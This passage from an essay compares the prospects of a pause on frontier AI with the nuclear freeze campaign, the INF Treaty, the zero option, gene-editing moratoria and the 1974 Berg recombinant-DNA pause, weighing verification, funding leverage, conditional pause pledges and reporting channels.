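Frontier AI, like the nuclear arms race, has few participants, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate. The INF Treaty is also an encouraging precedent for verification. Opponents of the freeze said nobody could verify compliance, but a few years later the American and Soviet governments accepted inspections inside each other's missile sites. Those inspectors had missiles to count, whereas an AI inspector could find a large data centre but could not so easily tell whether its owner had found a way to train a better model with the same chips.

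The freeze campaign's most effective tactic, pressing Congress to withhold money, would be much weaker against AI. Congress could limit the MX because taxpayers were paying for it, but private investors pay for most AI training. Pause campaigners would have to persuade legislators to pass a new restriction, which is harder than persuading them to withhold money. They also have less time. The INF Treaty came more than seven years after Forsberg's proposal, whereas the danger Amodei described in September 2026 could arrive within a year.

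The history of the zero option is more useful to campaigners. Anthropic and Demis Hassabis have made conditional offers to pause, which, like Reagan's offer in 1981, are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met. If a rival or a government did meet it, the companies might be embarrassed to refuse. Campaigners therefore have good reason to get such promises in writing, even from people they think are insincere. The comparison has a limit, because Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

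Gene editing gives less reason to expect that professional norms would restrain AI researchers. A scientist who edits embryos needs a clinic, a licence and the respect of colleagues, and can lose all three. An AI researcher needs no licence, and any penalty would have to come from an employer, which is usually the company that wants the more powerful model. AI developers could still provide the main thing gene editing lacked in 2018, a safe and obvious way for people who knew of a dangerous project to report it.

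### How people cite these cases

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter listed human germline modification (heritable gene editing) among technologies on which society had already "hit pause". They were right that most countries forbid it and that very few people have tried it. But governments never adopted a global moratorium, so the example does not show that a call for one can succeed. Reports on the 2025 call can give the false impression that a global moratorium was already in place. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) describes a "continued" moratorium, and Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes the call as extending one that scientists had first proposed after the 2018 births, but that earlier moratorium was only a proposal.

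Some critics of an AI pause draw the opposite lesson from the case. They count gene editing among the temporary moratoriums that became indefinite bans, and warn that a short AI pause could become indefinite too. In most countries, no temporary moratorium came first. Legislators in Germany and elsewhere passed lasting bans decades before anyone could edit an embryo reliably. The American measure is closest to what these critics describe, because Congress has kept renewing a one-year restriction.

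Biologists did once pause research and later resume it. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and most of the work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. Because that call succeeded, it cannot show what happens after a call is refused. Berg also signed the 2019 call on gene editing, which asked governments around the world to act. In 1974 he had needed the agreement of a small community of scientists, most of whom had no product to sell.
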